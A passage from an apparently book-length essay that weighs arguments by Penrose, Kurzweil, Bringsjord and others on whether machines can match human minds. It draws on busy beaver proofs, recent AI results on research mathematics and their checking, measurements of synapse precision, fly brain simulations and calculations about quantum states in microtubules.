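Michael Guerzhoy (2024) showed in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof behind this argument relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The proof needs a learning method that works on whatever distribution the hard problem supplies, including ones designed to hide their pattern, whereas an engineer needs one that works on human behaviour, which is a single, highly structured distribution. Boolean satisfiability is hard in the same worst-case sense, yet programs in the annual competitions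 solve very large examples because these have structure too.

The proof doesn't depend on the responses being human. The same reasoning would show that no machine could learn to label photographs "cat" or "dog", which neural networks learned to do years ago. Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that each learning system finds some patterns easier to learn than others. The theorem can't do either because it covers every possible distribution.

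The theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become larger without limit, so it doesn't show that any task of a fixed size, such as an hour's conversation or a week's work, is too hard to learn. Language models already predict what people will write next far better than chance, but for the same reason, this doesn't refute the theorem.

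## Machines and mathematicians on hard mathematical problems

A theorem about every possible kind of data can't predict how well a machine will do on a particular problem. Some critics name specific problems that they think need human insight, and anyone can test their claims by giving those problems to a machine. One is a puzzle about Turing machines, from which Kurzweil and Selmer Bringsjord drew opposite conclusions.

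### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó invented the busy beaver game in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute. It concerns Turing machines that have *n* states (rows in the machine's table of rules), use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of 0s. Some never stop. Among those that do, *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps any machine takes, and Σ(*n*) is the largest number of 1s any leaves on the tape.

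There are 6,561 possible tables with two states. This one is a winner:

| | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| State B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Stop |

The machine starts in state A, and its first five steps leave 1, 11, 11, 111 and 1111 on the tape. On the sixth step, it reads a 1 in state B and stops. Every two-state machine that runs for more than six steps runs forever, so *S*(2) is 6 and Σ(2) is 4.

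If a program could compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, it could determine whether any given *n*-state machine stops. It would run the machine for *S*(*n*) steps, and a machine still running after that would never stop. But this would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, even for machines that start on a blank tape. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) adds that, by the same argument, *S* must grow faster than any computable function.

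A program can still run all the *n*-state machines side by side and keep a record of the longest run that has ended. The record eventually reaches *S*(*n*), but the program can't determine when it has, because some machines are still running. The hard part is therefore proving that the remaining machines never stop.

### Opposite conclusions from one function

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil gave the busy beaver value, the number of 1s written, as 35 for six states, 22,961 for seven and about 10⁴³ for eight. He added that people had determined the value for ten states only with a computer's help. He concluded that "computers will prove more capable of solving unsolvable problems than humans will", because computers can keep track of such enormous numbers and brains cannot.

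All of these values are wrong. Kurzweil seems to have mistaken early lower bounds for exact values. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 35 as the number of 1s left by a six-state machine that M. Green found in 1964, and the figures for seven and eight states look like bounds from the same period. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that leaves 4,098 1s, so the value for six states could not be 35. The six-state record in BusyBeaverWiki, from June 2025, is too large for ordinary notation. Σ(6) is larger than the last of three towers of exponents, where the first tower has eight 10s and each later tower has as many 10s as the value of the one before it.

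When Kurzweil wrote, mathematicians had proved the exact values only up to four states. Computers help with these problems, but no computer had determined any of the values he gave.

Bringsjord and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *A New Gödelian Argument for Hypercomputing Minds Based on the Busy Beaver Problem* (2006). They argued that people had worked out the busy beaver function for one number of states after another, and that whenever people have the value for *n*, they can eventually find the value for *n* + 1. If so, people can find every value. No Turing machine can do this, so human minds would be hypercomputers. They called the argument formidable but not conclusive.

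The conclusion follows if the step from *n* to *n* + 1 always succeeds, but four values are very little evidence that it does, and one known machine gives a reason to doubt it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and stops only if it finds one. A proof of the value of *S*(748) would settle whether that machine stops, and so whether ZF is consistent. If ZF is consistent, Gödel's second theorem means that mathematicians will need axioms stronger than ZF to determine *S*(748).

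Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot determine the busy beaver number for 20 states, and that Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory, cannot determine it for 10. Kurzweil believed people had solved the 10-state case. Bringsjord can reply that people will find new axioms when they need them. This reply assumes, as Lucas's argument did, that people can always go beyond any given system, and there is no evidence for that in either case.

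### How people and programs settled five states

The pessimists had a poor record too. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that *S*(4) is 107. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that Marxen and Buntrock's machine, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the five-state winner. An online group called bbchallenge proved it in 2024.

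There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but most differ only in rules that the machine never uses or in the names of the states. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and fills in a rule only when the machine needs it, trying every possibility. That left 181,385,789 machines.

The group then wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether machines of some broad kind stop. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains none in which the machine stops, and is closed, meaning that no step of the machine leads out of it. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever.

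The deciders failed on thirteen machines, and people had to write a separate proof for each. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ apparently chaotic steps before it settles into a loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Hundreds of people took part, most of them without a university post. An anonymous contributor called mxdys wrote the final version of the proof entirely in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

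People supplied most of the ideas, and programs applied them to far more cases than anyone could examine by hand. This supports Kurzweil's view that computers help. It also poses a difficulty for Bringsjord, because the finished proof is a text in a formal system. An exhaustive search would eventually find it, so nothing in the result is beyond computation.

### Six states

Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about the earlier predictions, that nobody will ever prove the value of *S*(6). By 2025 about 1,214 of some 33 billion six-state machines remained unsettled. The best known is Antihydra, which in effect applies a simple rule over and over, starting with the number 8:

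*H*(*x*) = 3*x*/2 if *x* is even, and (3*x* − 1)/2 if *x* is odd

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if the sequence ever has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, it will almost certainly never stop, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it does at about 1 in 10^224,394,395. Nobody can prove that it never stops, because the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult problem about a similar rule.

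Researchers now use AI in this work too. A Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), describes a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge. One program finds repeated patterns in a machine's run, and the language model Gemini proposes a short rule that would explain them. The system then writes a proof of the rule and checks it in Lean, a program similar to Coq. It found rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had publicly analysed.

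The system turned each machine's confusing run into a clear arithmetical question, as people had done for Antihydra. It also got stuck at the same point, and nobody knows whether the eleven machines stop. If human insight could settle such cases and computation could not, six-state machines would be a good place to show it, but so far neither people nor programs have settled these cases.

### AI on research mathematics

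Language models have improved much faster on problems with known answers than on open ones. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to challenge specialists. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models. But in a test with a fixed budget, AI solved only 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

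A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems.

By 2026 the results were more substantial. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports a proof of the Cycle Double Cover conjecture, which concerns paths through networks. The model took just under an hour, with 64 copies working in parallel. Bloom called the proof very nice, short and elementary, and thought that someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspects that people tried the obvious version, saw it fail and gave up, while the AI kept trying small variations. If he is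 right, a result that a critic might have credited to insight came from persistence. But Bloom expects only a small proportion of open problems to be like this.

In September OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results from the same unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen more.

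The model attempted about 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI published a result for roughly one in eleven. It has not published the failures, though they would help mathematicians judge which kinds of problems are hard for the model.

### How far have mathematicians checked the results?

By late November, Lean had checked about 42 per cent of this work's main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

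Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. A correct Lean proof may also differ from the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team studied the Navier-Stokes result and found different arguments in the Lean code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the result probably holds, but anyone who studies the paper is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

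Some of the papers are also almost unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. This is a serious weakness because mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but it does not mean the theorem is false.

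On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a restricted form of Boolean satisfiability, and holds that every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps for the hardest cases with *n* variables, where *c* is a positive constant. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the proof assistant Lean confirmed a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis agreed to organise a review with a colleague. They warned that their involvement was not a certification, ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports.

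Specialists had relied on that hypothesis for about 25 years without a proof. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, so a cleverer algorithm can't overturn that result in the same way.

In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* listed reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The claim is recent and needs more checking, but the case against a special human insight doesn't depend on it, because the Cycle Double Cover proof would be enough to show that computation can solve a problem that resisted mathematicians for decades.

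### Penrose's chess positions

Penrose has also offered examples from chess. *Shadows of the Mind* shows a position in which Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but White's pawns form an unbroken wall across the board. White can draw easily by moving the king about behind the wall. Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess computers of its day, took a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game. Penrose concluded that it could calculate but did not understand what it was doing.

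In 2017 the Penrose Institute published another example. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, of which only the bishops can move. The bishops all move on dark squares, and White's pawns stand on light ones. White can therefore keep the king on light squares, where no bishop can attack it, and claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

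Most people who know the rules can follow this in a minute. A chess engine usually looks ahead a limited number of moves and then estimates who is winning, largely from the pieces on the board. It may calculate an enormous advantage for Black and miss the draw, which is fifty moves away.

That is a weakness of one method of calculation. The human argument describes a closed set of positions in which White never loses and can answer any Black move with a king move that stays in the set. The busy beaver deciders look for very similar sets, and a short program could check this one. Learning systems can also find such draws. Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Diversifying AI* (2023) that a team of varied versions of AlphaZero solved twice as many difficult puzzles as the ordinary program, including Penrose's positions. Ordinary engines can still misjudge blocked positions,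 so Penrose was right that they lack something people have. But it is a way of reasoning that programs can use, and nothing about it suggests non-computable physics.

### Borrowed insight

Penrose could reply, with some truth, that AI only reuses the insight of the people who wrote its training text. Bloom traces the main ideas of the Cycle Double Cover proof to a 1983 paper and complains that OpenAI did not cite it. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes drew on his and Alpöge's private drafts. OpenAI denies using their data. Sutherland adds, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that claims that a single agent solved a problem from one prompt remain unverified until others can repeat them.

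These doubts affect how much credit the machine deserves, but they don't show that the work needs something non-computable. Human mathematicians also learn from earlier papers. The training text is finite, so a Turing machine can store all of it. If a digital computer starts from that text and produces a new proof, every step from the text to the proof is a computation. Penrose could still say non-computable insight went into the original papers, but he would need a reason to think those proofs differ in kind from the new ones.

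A machine's success on particular problems does not refute Lucas and Penrose's argument from Gödel, which is about every formal system. A machine that had proved every known theorem would still have its own Gödel statement.

A proof also cannot show whether the machine that found it was conscious. Penrose believes that understanding requires consciousness, so he can say that a successful machine found the answer without understanding it. But if a machine can find the answer without understanding, then finding it is no longer evidence that people do so by non-computable means. Terence Tao, without relying on a theory of consciousness, similarly worries that AI companies produce answers without the insight that would help mathematicians solve the next problem.

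## Measurements and simulations of neurons

A machine can prove theorems without resembling a brain, but a brain emulation has to reproduce every process that affects what the brain does. Neuroscientists can identify these processes by measuring how precisely cells control their own signals, and by leaving details out of a model and checking whether it still behaves like the original.

### What a model of neurons may leave out

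Thomas Ray's objection about hormones in the bloodstream is part of a wider claim that nobody can separate the brain's structure and life support from its information processing. A neuron's membrane, for example, holds the cell together and also carries electrical signals.

The neuroscientist Anthony Bell, whom Kurzweil also quotes, focuses on what happens inside the cell. Molecular processes determine how strongly a neuron responds to incoming pulses, how readily it fires, which patterns of pulses it can produce and how likely it is to form new synapses. Bell concludes that anyone who studies these processes honestly would have to "reject the neuron level as a separate computing level". He thinks only the processes that cells use systematically all over the brain matter, not every molecule.

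Bell also argues that computers differ from brains because engineers design computer hardware not to interfere with the program, whereas a brain's hardware and program are inseparable. Kurzweil replies that some chips have an algorithm built into their circuits instead of a separate program, and that an ordinary computer can imitate any such chip. The reply is good because a program can represent physical interference without being disrupted by it.

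Kurzweil answers the objection about chemistry by arguing that researchers can describe all these processes mathematically and copy the brain's function as precisely as they need. Hormones, he says, are fairly easy to model because they carry little information and each one affects a great many synapses at once. He adds that a compact genome produces the brain's apparent complexity. Greater precision reduces rounding errors, but it doesn't address Bell's concern that the model omits whole processes.

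### How precisely a synapse keeps its strength

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses in electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's pulses, to the same dendrite, a branch that receives them. Both synapses in such a pair have been exposed to the same activity in the axon and the dendrite. If past activity determines a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecisely the cells control strength. Bartol and colleagues estimated strength from size, because the two are strongly correlated.

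The synapses in each pair were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of about 8 per cent. Across the sample, the largest were about sixty times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range had room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, each roughly 17 per cent larger than the one before. Identifying one of 26 sizes takes about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

Later estimates are somewhat lower. In 2018 Bromer and colleagues studied another part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, and found only about 6.5 distinguishable synapse sizes, or 2.7 bits. Half an hour after stimulation that strengthens synapses, there were about 13 sizes, or 3.7 bits. Samavat and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the synapses from the 2015 study with a different method and counted 24 sizes, which store between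 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The estimate therefore seems to depend more on the brain region than on the counting method.

These measurements are strong evidence against the idea that the brain relies on digits that a digital model would round off. A model with 8 bits per synapse can represent 256 strengths, about ten times as many as Bartol and colleagues could distinguish. Synapses also transmit unreliably, and Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse would need to average several minutes of activity to set its size so precisely. In the theorems of Maass and his colleagues, noise like this keeps analog machines within Turing's limit. However, measurements of synapse size in preserved tissue do not capture changes that last only a second, or chemical states that do not affect size.

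### The storage for a brain's synapses

If a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each stores 4.7 bits, the synaptic strengths take up 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. At the dentate gyrus's 2.7 bits per synapse, they would take up about 34 terabytes, and either amount would fit on a few large disks.

That list records only the strength of each synapse, not which neurons it connects. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) treats the two kinds of information separately. A synapse with *m* possible strengths can store at most log₂ *m* bits in its strength, and one that could have grown in any of *n* places can store at most log₂ *n* bits in its location. Kurzweil allows 70 bits to identify the two neurons at each synapse. For 10¹⁴ synapses, this takes 875 terabytes, about fifteen times as much as the strengths take.

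*On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes fuller records, which include the position and radius of the axon's ending and of the part of the dendrite it meets. In a box 17 centimetres long, a coordinate accurate to 10 nanometres takes 24 bits. The two positions have three coordinates each, so they take 144 bits per synapse and add 1,800 terabytes for the whole brain.

Even this record would be static. A working model also needs the electrical properties of each neuron, the rules by which synapses change during learning, and the effects of hormones and other chemical signals. The figure of 60 terabytes is also not an estimate of how much a person can remember. The limits in the 2014 paper assume an ideal observer who can read every strength and location directly, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons.

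### Imitating a single neuron

The simplest models of a neuron add up its inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. In a real neuron, inputs can affect one another in the dendrites before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how complicated this makes the neuron's output. They sent random pulses through more than a thousand synapses in a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a large cell from the rat's cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output, millisecond by millisecond.

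Accurate predictions required networks with five to eight layers. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. An NMDA receptor lets current into the cell only if a chemical signal has arrived and the voltage across the membrane has already risen. That current raises the voltage further and helps nearby receptors open. Several inputs close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell.

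Bell is right that molecules can change what a neuron computes. But the artificial networks learned to reproduce the effect from inputs and outputs alone, without representing any receptors. This supports Kurzweil's claim that a model can copy a cell's function without copying its chemistry.

The number of layers also depends on the kind of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) used an artificial neuron with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same pyramidal cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier networks needed millions. In both studies, the networks imitated a computer model of a neuron, so neither study could show whether anything the model left out was important. The model's synapses also had fixed strengths, so the studies did not test whether the networks could imitate a neuron that learns.

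### Simulating a fly's brain

A complete wiring diagram of a nervous system is called a connectome. After researchers had reconstructed one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it to build a model with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. All the neurons obey the same two equations:

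d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀))/*T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/τ

Here *v* is a neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input it has recently received. *T* is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, each of its synapses onto this neuron raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts, or lowers *g* by that amount if the other neuron is inhibitory. The neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts, and then returns to rest. Since *g* fades quickly, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

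Shiu and colleagues had to fit only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They took the rest from the connectome, earlier studies of flies and software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. They left out the shapes of individual neurons, learning, hormones and direct electrical connections between cells.

The model still predicted a good deal about feeding and grooming. When Shiu and colleagues activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube always fired. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, that motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons whose function was poorly understood would discourage feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments on living flies confirmed this.

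In total, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they tested were consistent with experiments. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the predictions were that nothing would happen. In the largest test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the feeding tube:

| Model's prediction | The feeding tube moved | It did not move |
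|---|---|---|
| Movement | 10 | 1 |
| No movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that did cause movement, which is better evidence of its accuracy. Outside this test, 84 per cent of its predictions were correct.

The model's failures help show which details matter. It handled some inhibitory neurons badly because its neurons never fire without input, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It was also wrong about Usnea, a type of neuron that is important for feeding in real flies. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea communicates partly through neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act beyond a single synapse. In Usnea alone, they reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, and this had the same effect on feeding as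 silencing the neurons. In this case, as Ray and Bell would expect, the wiring diagram left out chemistry that the behaviour depended on.

In another 2024 study, Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from electron microscope data and trained the remaining 734 adjustable numbers so that the network could detect movement in film clips. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, report that the network reproduced known properties of fly vision, including the directions of movement to which particular cells respond most, without being trained on recordings of the cells' activity. But detecting movement and extending a feeding tube are quick responses, and success with them doesn't show that so little detail would be enough to model memory or changes of mood.

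### Larger brains and Kurzweil's forecast

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the right outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

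By this standard, even the smallest brains are still difficult to measure and simulate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Models of it now reproduce some basic behaviours, but they cover only seconds of activity and leave out neuropeptides. Recordings show that the wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads through the worm's neurons. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells and pulses.

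In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that modelling every region of the human brain would take twenty years, and Zanichelli and colleagues published their survey as that period ended. By then, researchers had densely mapped the connections in only one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contained about 120,000 neurons. A similar-sized sample of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, contained roughly 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked the reconstructions of only 104 of them. Some computer simulations approached the size of a human brain, but they used simplified biology and mainly tested whether the hardware could run them.

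Kurzweil thought some brain regions could be modeled without a map of every synapse. Lloyd Watts's models of hearing, for example, needed far less computation than simulating every neuron in the auditory regions would. So the lack of a human connectome doesn't by itself refute Kurzweil's forecast for brain models. But the forecast also required researchers to work out what each region does, and it was much too optimistic, because they have not done that for most of the brain.

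The tools have improved, though more slowly than he hoped. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity of neural recordings grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling about every two and a half years. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

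Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. For simple models of neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single advanced chip can calculate that fast, but it holds less than a third of a terabyte. Finding the right settings for the model is harder, because researchers rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same brain, and different settings can often produce the same recorded activity.

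### Recalculating Kurzweil's delay

Kurzweil's estimates of the delay that extra complexity in microtubules would cause depend on how fast computing gets cheaper. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every *d* years, a *K*-fold increase in complexity causes a delay of

delay = *d* × log₂ *K*

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so Kurzweil's estimate of 9 years implies that price-performance doubles about every eleven months. He expects the next thousandfold increase to take 8 years and the one after that 7, because he assumes that growth will keep speeding up.

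Measured rates are much slower. Developers use graphics processors for most AI, and *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) covers 470 of them released between 2006 and 2021. Their computation per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or about every 2.1 years for the models popular in machine learning research. Epoch AI has since estimated that computation per dollar for leading AI chips grows by around 30 per cent a year, doubling every 2.6 years.

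| Growth in computation per dollar | Delay if neurons are 1,000 times more complex | A million times | A billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's accelerating growth | 9 years | 17 years | 24 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 15 years | 30 years | 45 years |
| Doubling every 2.07 years | 21 years | 41 years | 62 years |
| Doubling every 2.46 years | 25 years | 49 years | 74 years |
| 30 per cent a year | 26 years | 53 years | 79 years |

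At the measured rates, the delays are two to just over three times as long as Kurzweil's. They still do not make emulation impossible, but a fifty-year delay would be a serious problem for a forecast of 2045. The longest delays in the table are also the least reliable, since nobody knows whether chips will keep improving at the same rate for another seventy years. Better simulation methods could shorten the wait, but the large efficiency gains measured for language models do not show how quickly simulation methods will improve.

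The same formula works for complexity that researchers have already found in neurons. A network with a million adjustable numbers that uses each of them once a millisecond performs 10⁹ calculations per second. A hundred billion such neurons would need 10²⁰, which is ten thousand times Kurzweil's figure for the whole brain. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, this adds 33 years. Spieler and colleagues' artificial neuron has 10,000 adjustable numbers, which reduces the extra factor to a hundred and the delay to 16 years. The difference comes entirely from a more efficient description of the same cell, a large pyramidal neuron. Both figures are probably too high, because most neurons in the brain are much simpler.

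### Neither digital nor analog

The argument about whether a digital machine can copy an analog brain assumes that the brain is analog. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar argue instead, in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), that the brain computes in a way that is neither digital nor analog.

In their view, the brain is not analog, because a neuron's pulses are separate events. Treating a pulse as a 1 and its absence as a 0 does not make the brain digital either, because a digital computer works on strings of symbols in which both the type and the place of each symbol matter. Neurons have no known common clock that would divide time into places for 1s and 0s, and there is no general rule for combining the pulses of many neurons into one string. The rate and timing of a neuron's pulses are usually what matter, and both can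 vary by degrees.

Even if Piccinini and Bahar are right that the brain is not a digital computer, a digital computer may still be able to model it. Shiu and colleagues' fly model ran on ordinary digital hardware, even though it combined separate pulses with voltages that rise and fall smoothly. Whether such a model is good enough depends on which processes it includes and how accurately it represents them.

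### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Uploading has the highest standard for a "good enough" simulation, and neuroscientists do not yet know where the brain stores all the details of a person's memories and habits. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological features an emulation needs is an open question. Their candidates include hormones, neuropeptides and non-neuronal cells. Ray and Bell's objections are serious obstacles to uploading.

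A machine that only has to match an ability can leave out most of the biology. Liu and colleagues (2024) built a robot whose control system imitates a simplified version of the circuit that young zebrafish use to keep their place in a current. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the robot could hold its position in moving water using only its cameras. Language models don't simulate any brain circuit, and their artificial neurons are far simpler than the pyramidal cell that Beniaguev and colleagues studied, yet they can write programs and prove theorems. The difficulty of copying neurons is therefore a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's schedule for uploading people, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines will become as intelligent as people.

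## Calculations of how long quantum states last in microtubules

Penrose argues that people understand mathematics through a non-computable process, which he and Hameroff place in microtubules. If he is right, a brain emulation could include every synapse, hormone and neuropeptide and still leave this process out. The argument from Gödel does not establish that the process exists, but it might exist anyway, and physicists can calculate whether the quantum states it needs would last long enough in a living cell.

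### Why Penrose wants new physics

In ordinary quantum mechanics, an undisturbed quantum state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. When someone measures the system, the state jumps to one of the possible results, and the theory gives only the probability of each. A Turing machine can simulate the smooth changes, and the random jumps do not help solve undecidable problems. A brain that used only ordinary quantum mechanics therefore could not do what Penrose thinks people can do.

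Penrose looks for the missing ability in the conflict between the two rules. A measuring device is made of atoms, which should follow the first rule, so it is unclear why the second ever applies. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) presents this gap in quantum theory as the only serious candidate for a non-computable process that could matter to a brain. Objective reduction fills the gap by making the jump a physical event that happens whether or not anyone is measuring.

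Gravity causes the event. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places at once would curve them in two ways at once, and Penrose thinks such a combination is unstable. On average it lasts for

τ ≈ ħ/*E*

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If the arrangements differ only by a shift, *E* is the energy it would take to pull one copy of the object away from the other against their gravity. The more mass a superposition displaces, the sooner it collapses. An isolated electron might take thousands of years or more, but a ten-kilogram cat would take far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

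This formula is computable. It gives an average time, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and in the current form of the theory the actual moment of collapse is random. Penrose needs a further law that selects the outcome in a way no program could reproduce. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, are sympathetic to Orch OR but describe this law as yet to be formulated. The theory therefore still lacks the one step that would answer the argument from Gödel. Calculations about microtubules can show only whether such a law, if found, could act there.

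### From a protein to a moment of experience

Orch OR describes a repeating cycle:

1. The wall of a microtubule usually consists of 13 columns of tubulin. Each tubulin has at least two possible states, so it can act as a bit, or as a qubit when it is in a superposition of both.
2. Neighbouring tubulins affect one another's states and together carry out a quantum computation. Synapses and proteins attached to the microtubule tune this computation, which is the "orchestration" in the theory's name.
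3. The superposition stays isolated from its surroundings until it has lasted for about ħ/*E*.
4. It then collapses, leaving each tubulin in a definite state, and the result influences whether the neuron fires.
5. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

Physicists doubt the third step most, and Hameroff and Penrose agree that it is essential. If nearby water and ions join the superposition, they add displaced mass and make the collapse happen sooner. Their random motion also affects which state survives. This would hide any non-computable influence and make the result look just like ordinary decoherence.

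The theory originally put each collapse at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves of about 40 cycles per second that often accompany consciousness. The energy required is then

*E* ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules

which is about a trillionth of the thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature.

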